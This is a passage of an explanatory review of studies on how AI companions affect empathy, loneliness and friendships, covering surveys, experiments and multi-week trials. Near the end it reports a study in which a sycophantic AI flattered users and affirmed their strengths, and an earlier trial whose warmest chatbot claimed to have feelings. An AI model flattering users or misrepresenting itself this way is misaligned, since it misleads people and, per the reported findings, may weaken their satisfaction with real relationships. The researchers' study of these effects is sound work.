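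The second main experiment, with 451 people, is the best test of the explanation. It used the same two videos, but half of the participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. Participants then rated statements about people in general, such as that they are mechanical and cold or lack self-restraint. Among those who had not read about the special vision, the dancing robot led to more dehumanization than the parkour robot did (3.32 against 2.99, with higher scores meaning more dehumanization). Among those who had, the result reversed (2.83 against 3.16). A robot that is plainly unlike us seems to remind people what humans have in common. The result also counts against the idea that people devalue humans because impressive machines make them feel inferior, since the more impressive robot, the one with special vision, should then have increased dehumanization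 more.

It is hard to know which of these results applies to AI companions. They offer the kind of emotional responsiveness that Kim and McGill think causes the effect. But the heavy users in Manoli's study mostly saw their chatbots as unlike people, and valued some of the differences. If users see a companion as a different kind of thing, its effect may be closer to that of the robot with X-ray vision. Nobody in these experiments had a relationship with the machine, and a person's view of humanity after a year with a chatbot will also depend on many other things.

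The London School of Economics titled its summary of the research *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025). That title goes further than the first experiment, which measured support for policies at imaginary companies rather than behavior toward real people, and found a difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Still, companies could follow the summary's advice at little cost by emphasizing what makes AI different from humans and reminding customers when they are dealing with a real person.

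### Empathy for a suffering tree

Some experiments have found gains. In *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes* (Spangenberger, Reuth and colleagues, 2026), 122 trainee teachers in Germany learned about selective logging, which means felling only certain trees in a forest. A third of them read a letter from a tree in the Amazon. The others spent five to ten minutes chatting with one of two versions of an AI that played the tree. The researchers named the versions "empathic" and "compassionate", after the language that people with those traits tend to use. The empathic tree talked about itself and its pain, while the compassionate tree was optimistic and talked about connection.

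Students who chatted with the empathic tree reported more perspective-taking than those who chatted with the compassionate one (7.43 against 6.09, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected distress to interfere with thinking. The empathic tree did cause more distress, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. One student found it "very whiny" and complained of learning too little about logging, although all three groups gained about the same amount of knowledge. Students who chatted with either tree did not report clearly more perspective-taking than those who read the letter, and the result of that comparison depended on whether the researchers excluded one unusual participant.

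"Empathic" is a confusing name for a chatbot that mostly described its own suffering. The students may have taken its perspective because it seemed to need something, as people did when the chatbot Jamie apologized and complained about its hot, dusty workplace. Most AI companions comfort the user more than they describe their own suffering, so they may not prompt users to take their perspective in the same way.

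The students also rated their own perspective-taking, and no one can check a guess about how a tree feels. The exercise might make them more attentive to people, but the experiment measured only empathy toward the tree and a sense of connection to nature.

### Help with writing a kind reply

AI can also help people while they comfort others. Ong cites an early study of mental health volunteers by Sharma and colleagues (2023), in which AI suggestions often improved the volunteers' messages, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

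The improvement is good for the people who received the messages, but it doesn't show that the volunteers learned anything, because they still had the AI's help when the researchers measured it. To test learning, a trial could have volunteers practise with the AI for a few weeks, then compare their unaided replies with those of volunteers who had practised without it. It should also include an empathic accuracy task, to test their understanding as well as their wording.

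Such training might appeal most to people who care about a friend's troubles but never know what to say. Suggestions might help them express empathy much better, even if their understanding stayed the same. The training would help less with people who aren't motivated to reply.

### Human comfort or AI comfort

Chatbots would seem more likely to crowd out human empathy if people preferred AI's comfort to each other's. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested whether they do, using a version of the card task described earlier. Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a card from a deck labelled "human" or one labelled "AI", read a caring reply that really came from that source, and rated it.

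| Situation | Participants | Chose the human reply | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, online adults | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events, students | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| Their own experiences, online adults | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

The ratings, on seven-point scales, are for overall reply quality in the first study and empathy in the others. People chose human replies somewhat more often in every study, but rated the AI replies higher when they read them. The preference for humans is an average, and in the first and last studies about a quarter of people chose AI most of the time. These people may be the most likely to end up with an AI companion, though the studies didn't follow them to find out.

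AI's large lead in the first two studies was partly due to who wrote the human replies. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote all of them, 40 each, to fictional people. The third study used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders, and AI's lead almost disappeared. In the fourth, participants described six events from their own lives and later received personal replies. The human replies came from strangers on the internet, so the result doesn't show that people would rate a chatbot above a close friend.

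Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, but they also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. This weakens the previous section's argument that people may hold friends to a different standard from chatbots because a friend's sympathy takes effort. If people judge effort by a message's length and polish, Ana's short text from a busy day will compare badly with ChatGPT's three paragraphs on effort too. Her text may still mean more to Ben because it came from her, but studies with strangers can't measure that.

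People also respond to a message differently depending on whether they think a human or AI wrote it. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You* describes an experiment by the psychologist Anat Perry, in which 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. Half expected an answer from a human and half from ChatGPT, but AI wrote all the answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Perry's work shows that many people prefer a human source even when the words are identical. Wenger and colleagues describe a finding that people rated supposedly human replies as less empathic the more they suspected that AI had edited them. Messages that volunteers write with AI suggestions might therefore lose some of their value if the recipients found out.

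All of these studies are about receiving empathy. None of the participants had to comfort anyone, so their preference for human or AI replies doesn't measure how much empathy they would give.

### Imagining life with a companion

Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on a pair of experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. They asked 167 university students to read a scenario in which they talked to a chatbot that either used empathic language and emoticons or gave standard, robotic replies. Students who read about the empathic chatbot reported better psychological well-being (such as mood, self-esteem and a sense of purpose) but worse social well-being (how well they fit into their community and get on with people face to face). Both differences seemed to depend on how close they felt to the chatbot.

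A second experiment with 350 students added augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real world. Some students watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room. This made them feel closer to the empathic chatbot and increased both the benefit to psychological well-being and the harm to social well-being.

Reading a scenario for a few minutes can't have changed how often these students saw their friends. Their answers are better understood as predictions about life with a chatbot they had never used. The predictions could be right. In online comments about Replika that the researchers collected before the experiments, one user wrote of having hardly any time left to meet friends in person. But the students may also have been repeating a familiar story about lonely people and their phones.

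## Surveys of adults, adolescents and children

Surveys can reach people that ten-minute experiments can't, such as someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year. But researchers usually question people only once and have no control over who uses a chatbot. If heavy users are lonelier or worse at reading faces, the chatbot may have changed them, or they may have been like that before they started using it.

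### How many people have an AI companion

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

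Only 7% of respondents lacked a strong in-person friendship, so even if all of that 7% used AI companions, about 79% of companion users would still have one. Companion users reported more loneliness than other young people, but Gallup's researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether loneliness had led people to AI or AI use had made them lonelier.

Young Life, a Christian youth organization, got a similar result when it surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of these users said it was easier to open up to the chatbot than to certain friends or family members. Since most people have a relative they would rather not confide in, this doesn't show that users find chatbots easier to talk to than people in general.

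Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, reported a much higher figure in 2025, finding that 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. But it described companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk to whenever they want, and it counted anyone who had ever tried one. Michael Robb, its head of research, says most young people use them for entertainment or out of curiosity, according to Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*. A teenager who chatted with a Character.AI character once for fun would count toward the 72%, but might not tell Gallup that they had used AI as a companion.

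| Who | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Say they have an AI companion | More than a third | Crossmap News |
| US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% | Common Sense Media |
| US teenagers | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% | Common Sense Media |
| US teenagers | Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | Common Sense Media |
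| Preteens | Use AI chatbots | 20% | Children and Screens |
| Children aged 8–9 | Use AI chatbots | 9% | Children and Screens |

The narrowest of Common Sense Media's three figures matches Gallup's, so the surveys disagree less than their headlines suggest.

Adults' answers also depend on the question. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Some of these people may have grown close to a chatbot without meaning to. Others were probably describing a role the chatbot played in a story.

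Companionship is a small share of how people use general-purpose assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

None of these figures measures how many people are attached to a chatbot. Someone can use AI as a companion now and then without turning to it first for comfort or missing it when it's gone. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the companionship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

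### Reading eyes and liking ChatGPT

Surveys of chatbot users rarely test how well the users understand other people. Suriano and colleagues tested this in 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They recruited participants through WhatsApp contacts and social media, and gave them the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and questionnaires about attachment to ChatGPT, autistic traits and social anxiety.

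People with lower test scores tended to be more attached to ChatGPT (r = −0.195). The link is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variance in attachment. In a randomly chosen pair of participants, the one with the lower score would be more attached about 56% of the time. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.30.

Suriano and colleagues think that poor theory of mind leads to attachment. People with more autistic traits often find faces and tone of voice hard to interpret, and a text chatbot has neither. Its replies are also more predictable than a person's, so people who find others confusing may grow fond of it. The researchers built a statistical model in which autistic traits lead to lower theory of mind scores, which lead to stronger attachment. The scores accounted for about 30% of the association between autistic traits and attachment.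 Social anxiety was almost uncorrelated with attachment (r = 0.03), so the attached users don't seem to have been mainly socially anxious people.

The study used a general sample, although the paper's title refers to "individuals with autistic traits". Participants averaged 20.7 out of 50 for autistic traits, well below the cutoff of 29 that clinicians commonly use.

The evidence for the model is weaker than the paper suggests. Because the researchers ran many tests, they decided to accept a result only if its p-value was below 0.003. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none.) The p-value was 0.004 for the step from test scores to attachment and 0.006 for the whole sequence, so neither met the threshold, although the paper treats both as significant. The simple correlation between test scores and attachment does meet it.

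Careless answers could also produce a correlation like this. Someone who clicks at random would get about nine of the 36 photographs right, far below the average of 21, and would score near the middle of the attachment scale, far above the average of 22. If that scale runs from 12 to 84, about 11 such people among the 286 participants would be enough to create the whole correlation. The lowest test score was 5, which is worse than guessing, so at least one participant probably wasn't trying.

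### Why one survey can't show what came first

If the correlation between low test scores and attachment to ChatGPT is real, it may arise because people who find others hard to read take to ChatGPT, as Suriano and colleagues think. Or people may become worse at reading others because they talk to ChatGPT instead, as Turkle's argument about lost practice implies. Something else could also explain both. For example, the Eyes Test rewards a large vocabulary, so someone who struggles with words might do badly on it and also be especially fond of software that writes well.

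Ben's answers on the day of the survey would be the same in all three cases. The statistical model can't distinguish between them, because the researchers chose the direction of its arrows, and a model with an arrow reversed often fits the data about as well. Suriano and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, but they interpret low theory of mind as making attachment easier. Citing the study as evidence that chatbots damage theory of mind reverses that interpretation, and the data can't support either claim.

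Testing people before they first use a chatbot and again some months later would help tell these explanations apart. If Suriano and colleagues are right, people with low scores at the start should be more likely to become attached, and their scores should then stay about the same. If users lose practice, the scores of those who become attached should fall.

### Confiding in Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues' survey, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, has the same limitation but gives far more detail about what people do with their chatbots. Participants had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. They answered six questions about their well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Of these participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

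People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48). The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships (−0.47). Zhang and colleagues also found a gap when they identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot or from their chats.

More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with *higher* well-being, but not among the people who donated their chats. The intensity scale covers emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent with them, so it partly measures enthusiasm.

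The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was larger among people who confided more. It was 0.28 points for those who confided an average amount and 0.66 points for those who confided a lot (one standard deviation above average), and there was no gap for those who confided little. The figures are described as standardized, but the models' baseline of around 4.5 suggests that well-being was still in its original units. The pattern depends on only about 133 people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. When the researchers used people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their main reason for use, they found no clear effect of confiding.

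Confiding in another person usually goes with closeness and better well-being, so Zhang and colleagues think the result may mean that chatbots don't offer the same benefit. But of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress, 18.0% with suicidal thoughts and 17.5% with substance use. A simpler explanation is that people with these problems tend to have low well-being whether or not they tell a chatbot.

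The survey found mixed evidence for the compensation view, which holds that people turn to chatbots because they lack human support. Participants with fewer people to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided more in the chatbots. But single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use chatbots this way.

Using AI for companionship also didn't seem to make up for a lack of friends. People with few close contacts had lower well-being, and the difference was about as large among companionship users as among everyone else. Given the margin of error, companionship use could offset up to about 30% of that difference.

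In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, well-being rose with intensity of chatbot use, and more steeply for people with few close contacts (by about 0.36 points per standard deviation) than for those with many (0.14). Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern as heavy chatbot use weakening the benefits of friendship, but it could also mean that chatbots do the most for people with the fewest friends. A single survey can't show which interpretation is right. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), however, reports that intense use among people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being, which is the opposite of what the paper's figures show.

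### Seven kinds of companion user

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika, and only about 12% of the reasons they gave for starting were about companionship.

People who had longer sessions were very slightly lonelier (r = 0.10), but frequency of chatbot use had no clear link to loneliness. Once the researchers accounted for personality, social contacts and problematic use, session length no longer predicted loneliness (β = 0.06). Loneliness was much more strongly linked to neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low mood (β = 0.36), and to having a smaller social network (β = −0.32 for network size).

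Chatbots could still be doing harm. If long chats lead Ben to see less of his friends, and he becomes lonely as a result, comparing him only with people who have equally few friends will hide that harm.

Liu and colleagues then used software to sort participants into seven groups with similar answers.

| Type of user | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low |
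| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Minimal | Average |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users had the highest scores for problematic use, which includes losing control over the habit and feeling low without the chatbot. The lonely moderate users had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to people, whereas the fulfilled dependent users had an adequate social life and thought that chatbots had improved their dealings with others. Perhaps an active social life protects people from the effects of heavy use, or perhaps people with plenty of friends have fewer problems to escape from.

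The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Their silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.04. The average participant was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own, so another survey might well produce different groups.

Liu and colleagues also measured empathy for the chatbot, which was higher among people who used companions more (r above 0.3). They worry that some lonely users could lose trust in other people, and empathy for them, over time. They surveyed each participant only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone had changed.

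### Users who see a mind in the chatbot

Many users think their companion has been good for their relationships. For *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) asked 82 Replika users in early 2023 to rate its effect on them from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The averages were 5.16 for their social interactions, 4.84 for relationships with family and friends, and 5.57 for self-esteem. One woman who had been through relationship trauma wrote that Replika had "made me a better communicator". When asked to imagine having a relationship with Replika, 135 people who didn't use it expected close to no effect, with averages between 3.80 and 4.15.

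Users who saw more of a mind in Replika reported more social benefit. The correlation was 0.52 for how humanlike they thought it was, 0.44 for how conscious, 0.43 for how able to feel and 0.32 for how able to think and act. (In Hwang's survey, by contrast, the ability to think and act was the perception most consistently linked to feeling that one was with a friend.)

Guingrich and Graziano suggest two explanations. People who see the chatbot as similar to themselves may get more out of talking to it, or people with unmet social needs may be more inclined to see a mind in it and may also have more to gain from the conversations.

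The non-users' answers suggest a third explanation. Their correlation between humanlikeness and expected benefit was 0.50, almost the same as for users, even though they had never had a relationship with Replika to benefit from. Much of the link may therefore come from people's general attitude to the technology, since someone who likes the idea of Replika will probably rate it highly on most things.

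The researchers also found their users through a Reddit forum for Replika, which was unlikely to include people whose friendships had suffered and who had deleted the app. They didn't ask the users' friends and relatives either. A user may feel that Replika has made him a better listener, but the people he listens to are in a better position to judge.

### Children and adolescents

A seven-year-old is still learning social skills that an adult user of AI companions has had decades to learn. Children who can pass the standard theory of mind test still take years to master sarcasm, white lies and mixed feelings. If a chatbot replaced some of their time with people, an adult's social skills might decline slightly, whereas a child might miss the chance to develop some of those skills.

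Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* that young children learn to read expressions, settle disagreements and manage their feelings through exchanges in which both sides adjust to each other. Two children who want the same toy have to work out who gets it, which a child doesn't have to do with a chatbot. Çeri and Yılmaz think AI is most likely to do harm when a child uses it alone instead of spending time with parents or friends. They expect it to help when an adult directs a short session toward a particular skill, as therapists have done with social robots for autistic children.

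Other factors could make the effects smaller. Most children still spend much of the day with other children at school. Much of the time teenagers spend with a chatbot may also replace other screen time. In Gallup's survey, 72% of respondents said they spent their time online scrolling through short videos, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely. Talking to a chatbot might even be better social practice than scrolling.

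Direct evidence is scarce, so Çeri and Yılmaz rely largely on research about other technologies and older children. They cite a meta-analysis of 38 studies in which children who used screens more had slightly weaker language skills (r = −0.14), a different outcome from empathy. They also cite a study of preteens at an outdoor camp, which appears to be the basis for Turkle's claim that empathy recovers after five days without phones. Neither involved an AI companion. Çeri and Yılmaz acknowledge that these findings may not apply to young children, and that nobody has tested their model of how different kinds of media affect development.

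Researchers know more about voice assistants. In the study described earlier of 18 families with Google Home, children were more likely than adults to see the device as a member of the family, and they thought it could think and feel. Guingrich and Graziano recount that those aged five to seven became emotionally attached to it. Other researchers found that voice assistants sometimes caused arguments at home, but also got family members talking to each other.

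A child who thinks a smart speaker has feelings isn't necessarily confused about people. Children say similar things about their teddy bears, and wondering whether Google Home is sad takes some theory of mind. Çeri and Yılmaz cite research suggesting that primary school children attribute human qualities to voice assistants without treating them as fully equivalent to people. In another study they cite, younger adolescents were more likely than older ones to treat a chatbot as a person and to react to it with positive emotions. Children may grow out of treating devices this way, but a companion that remembers their birthday and asks about their day could make the habit last longer than a speaker that plays music and sets timers.

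The most important question about empathy is whether children who use AI companions come to understand and care about people less than they otherwise would. Çeri and Yılmaz's September 2026 review describes no study that has followed children's empathy over time to find out, though one may exist, since the review wasn't designed to find every relevant study. Çeri and Yılmaz call for research that tracks children's development as they use AI.

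A study that followed children over time would need a comparison group. Children get better at understanding others as they grow up, so companion users would probably improve from one year to the next even if the chatbot was slowing their development. Researchers would have to compare them with children of the same age who had similar friendships and scores at the start, but no AI companion. They would also need to begin early, since some eight-year-olds already use chatbots.

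## Trials that assign people to weeks of chatbot use

Trials avoid the main weakness of surveys because researchers randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. But most participants didn't have an AI companion before, and they talked to one for a few minutes a day because researchers paid them to. The trials so far have lasted one to five weeks, and their results conflict on whether chatbots leave people less lonely, lonelier or about the same.

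### Relief after each conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to talk to "Jessie", a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie had instructions to be caring and friendly, and kept notes on what each user had said. A control group's only task was to rate their loneliness once a day. Of the 826 people in the two groups, 676 finished the week.

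Average loneliness fell from 36.64 out of 100 before a conversation with the chatbot Jessie to 30.74 after it (d = 0.20). After chatting, users were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. In the statistical model, the control group's loneliness rating was roughly 36, about five points above the chatbot users' ratings after a session and almost the same as their ratings before one. Both groups became a little less lonely over the week, perhaps because people liked having someone check in on them. On Friday, before that day's chat, people who had been confiding in Jessie since Monday were about as lonely as those who had only filled in a form.

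More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because chatting took 20 minutes a day and the control group's form took about one minute. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran single-session experiments that help explain the relief. In one, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger from the same recruitment website (d = 0.25 and 0.24). Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. In another, Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a formal assistant running on the same model. People also felt more "heard" by Jessie than by the assistant (71 out of 100, against 25).

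Asking people how lonely they are just before and just after a chat might prompt them to say that it helped, so participants in the last experiment rated their loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.62 among people who had talked to Jessie and 36.91 among people who had used a chatbot that would discuss only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion (d = 0.40). Most of the gap is probably due to Jessie reducing loneliness rather than the other chatbot increasing it, because the other chatbot had left loneliness unchanged in the previous experiment.

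### Three or four weeks of daily use

Fang and colleagues asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything or to get a daily prompt on a personal or an impersonal topic.

The prompts changed the conversations. A second paper from the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that emotional support and empathy made up more than 40% of conversations in the personal group and a much smaller share in the other two. But in the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use.

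People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. These associations were very small in the first version of the paper, with β no larger than about 0.06. The trial also didn't randomly assign how long people talked, so, as in a survey, the associations don't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the month, but people without a chatbot might have changed in the same way. Phang and colleagues, who worked on the same trial, say they would add a group without AI if they ran it again.

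In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 US-recruited adults to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, satisfaction with their friendships and social life, or how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

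The groups differed only in what the researchers call the desire to socially connect. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer clear after three. The three statements on the scale were about wanting or needing support, company and someone to talk to "right now". Higher scores might mean that talking to Replika made people keener to see their friends, but a person could also agree with all three statements because they were having a bad day.

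People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (the correlation was 0.71 by the final day). But seeing it as humanlike was not linked to their scores for social health, which covered how they felt about their friends and family. Some participants attributed mental states to the word games, and after the first week they tended to say that the games had helped their relationships. As in Guingrich and Graziano's earlier survey of Replika users, general enthusiasm for the technology could explain much of this.

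In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, while 62% of those from the other group had kept playing word games such as Wordle. This is reassuring about how habit-forming Replika is for the average person, but it is weak evidence about the minority who become very attached, since a sample of 155 people would include only a few of them.

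### Warmer chatbots and stronger attachment

A chatbot's manner may matter more than whether someone uses one. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested this with 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a language model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk's team used one to set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, at five levels. The warmest version joked, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

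Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics or UK politics, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People became more attached to warm versions of the chatbot than to cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, those who used warm versions felt about ten points better understood and were six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. The warmest version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, perhaps because its warmth seemed excessive.

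In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only four points. Meanwhile, sadness about the conversations ending rose by about two points a week. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people want something more while liking it less, and found that pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will develop it.

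It's not clear that this pattern is an early form of dependence. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people are often sad when something they enjoy ends, even if they don't depend on it.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to stay and say goodbye to the chatbot. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once. But people said goodbye fairly often even to the coldest version, so some were probably being polite. Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots socially also became more attached to them, but not more dependent on them.

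The chatbot's warmth had little effect on participants' social or emotional health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires about loneliness and social networks into one measure of social health. People with warm and cold chatbots ended the month 0.04 standard deviations apart on this measure, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out a large effect in either direction. The two groups' emotional health was the same.

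The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who had discussed emotional subjects had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. But participants were not randomly assigned to the parallel study, and it is hard to see why discussing UK policy with a chatbot for a month would improve emotional health.

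### Texting a classmate instead

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a person by randomly assigning 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, others chatted with "Sam", an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

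Only the students who texted each other were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, did not reduce loneliness more than journaling did, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to continue afterwards.

In De Freitas's experiment, by contrast, a stranger and a chatbot reduced loneliness about equally. The stranger was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never meet again. Li's students had a partner at the same university, and the pairs met in person at the start, according to a summary by Metko. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from making a friend on campus rather than from the texting.

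Li's trial is also one of the few with evidence about empathy between people. Sam's messages expressed more understanding and care than the human partners' messages did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, and that they have no chance to give it to a chatbot.

This is decent evidence for Turkle's premise that a chatbot has no needs and so gives people little practice at empathy. Sam had no homesickness or failed midterm for the students to be kind about. But the trial doesn't show that the students' empathy weakened.

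### More dinners alone

The largest of these trials had the worst results for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

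*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial with 12,365 participants. The people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but also spent less time with friends and family in person. This is direct evidence of social displacement, which the researchers had no particular reason to expect. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), they gave reasons why AI might bring people closer to others and reasons why it might replace other people, and said they couldn't tell from theory which effect would be stronger.

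The word "consistently" in the abstract refers to the direction of these effects, and the abstract doesn't give their size. A trial this big can detect very small effects. The plan was to have 8,000 people at the end, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, where the standard deviation is often around 2. The actual effects could well be larger.

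The chats were brief, so they probably didn't directly replace time with friends. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which would leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. For example, someone who spends ten minutes every evening telling ChatGPT what is wrong with their life may feel less like seeing a friend afterwards.

The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to a machine from that of thinking about personal problems every day for a month. A third group that kept a diary would have helped. The control group could also keep using AI, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), and all participants self-reported how many days they had used it. Both would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the true effect of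 daily personal conversations may be somewhat larger.

### Less satisfying friends

According to the theory of raised expectations, people get used to a chatbot's sympathy and then find their friends' sympathy disappointing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the first half of this theory in five studies with 3,075 US participants.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from someone close than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. In the second study, 391 people talked with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. The sycophantic AI provided more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but its practical advice was no better.

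In the third study, 592 people talked through a problem with one of the two AIs and then thought about discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but someone who feels this way might not go on to discuss the problem with that person.

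The main study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, and the AI kept no memory between conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The sycophantic and neutral groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

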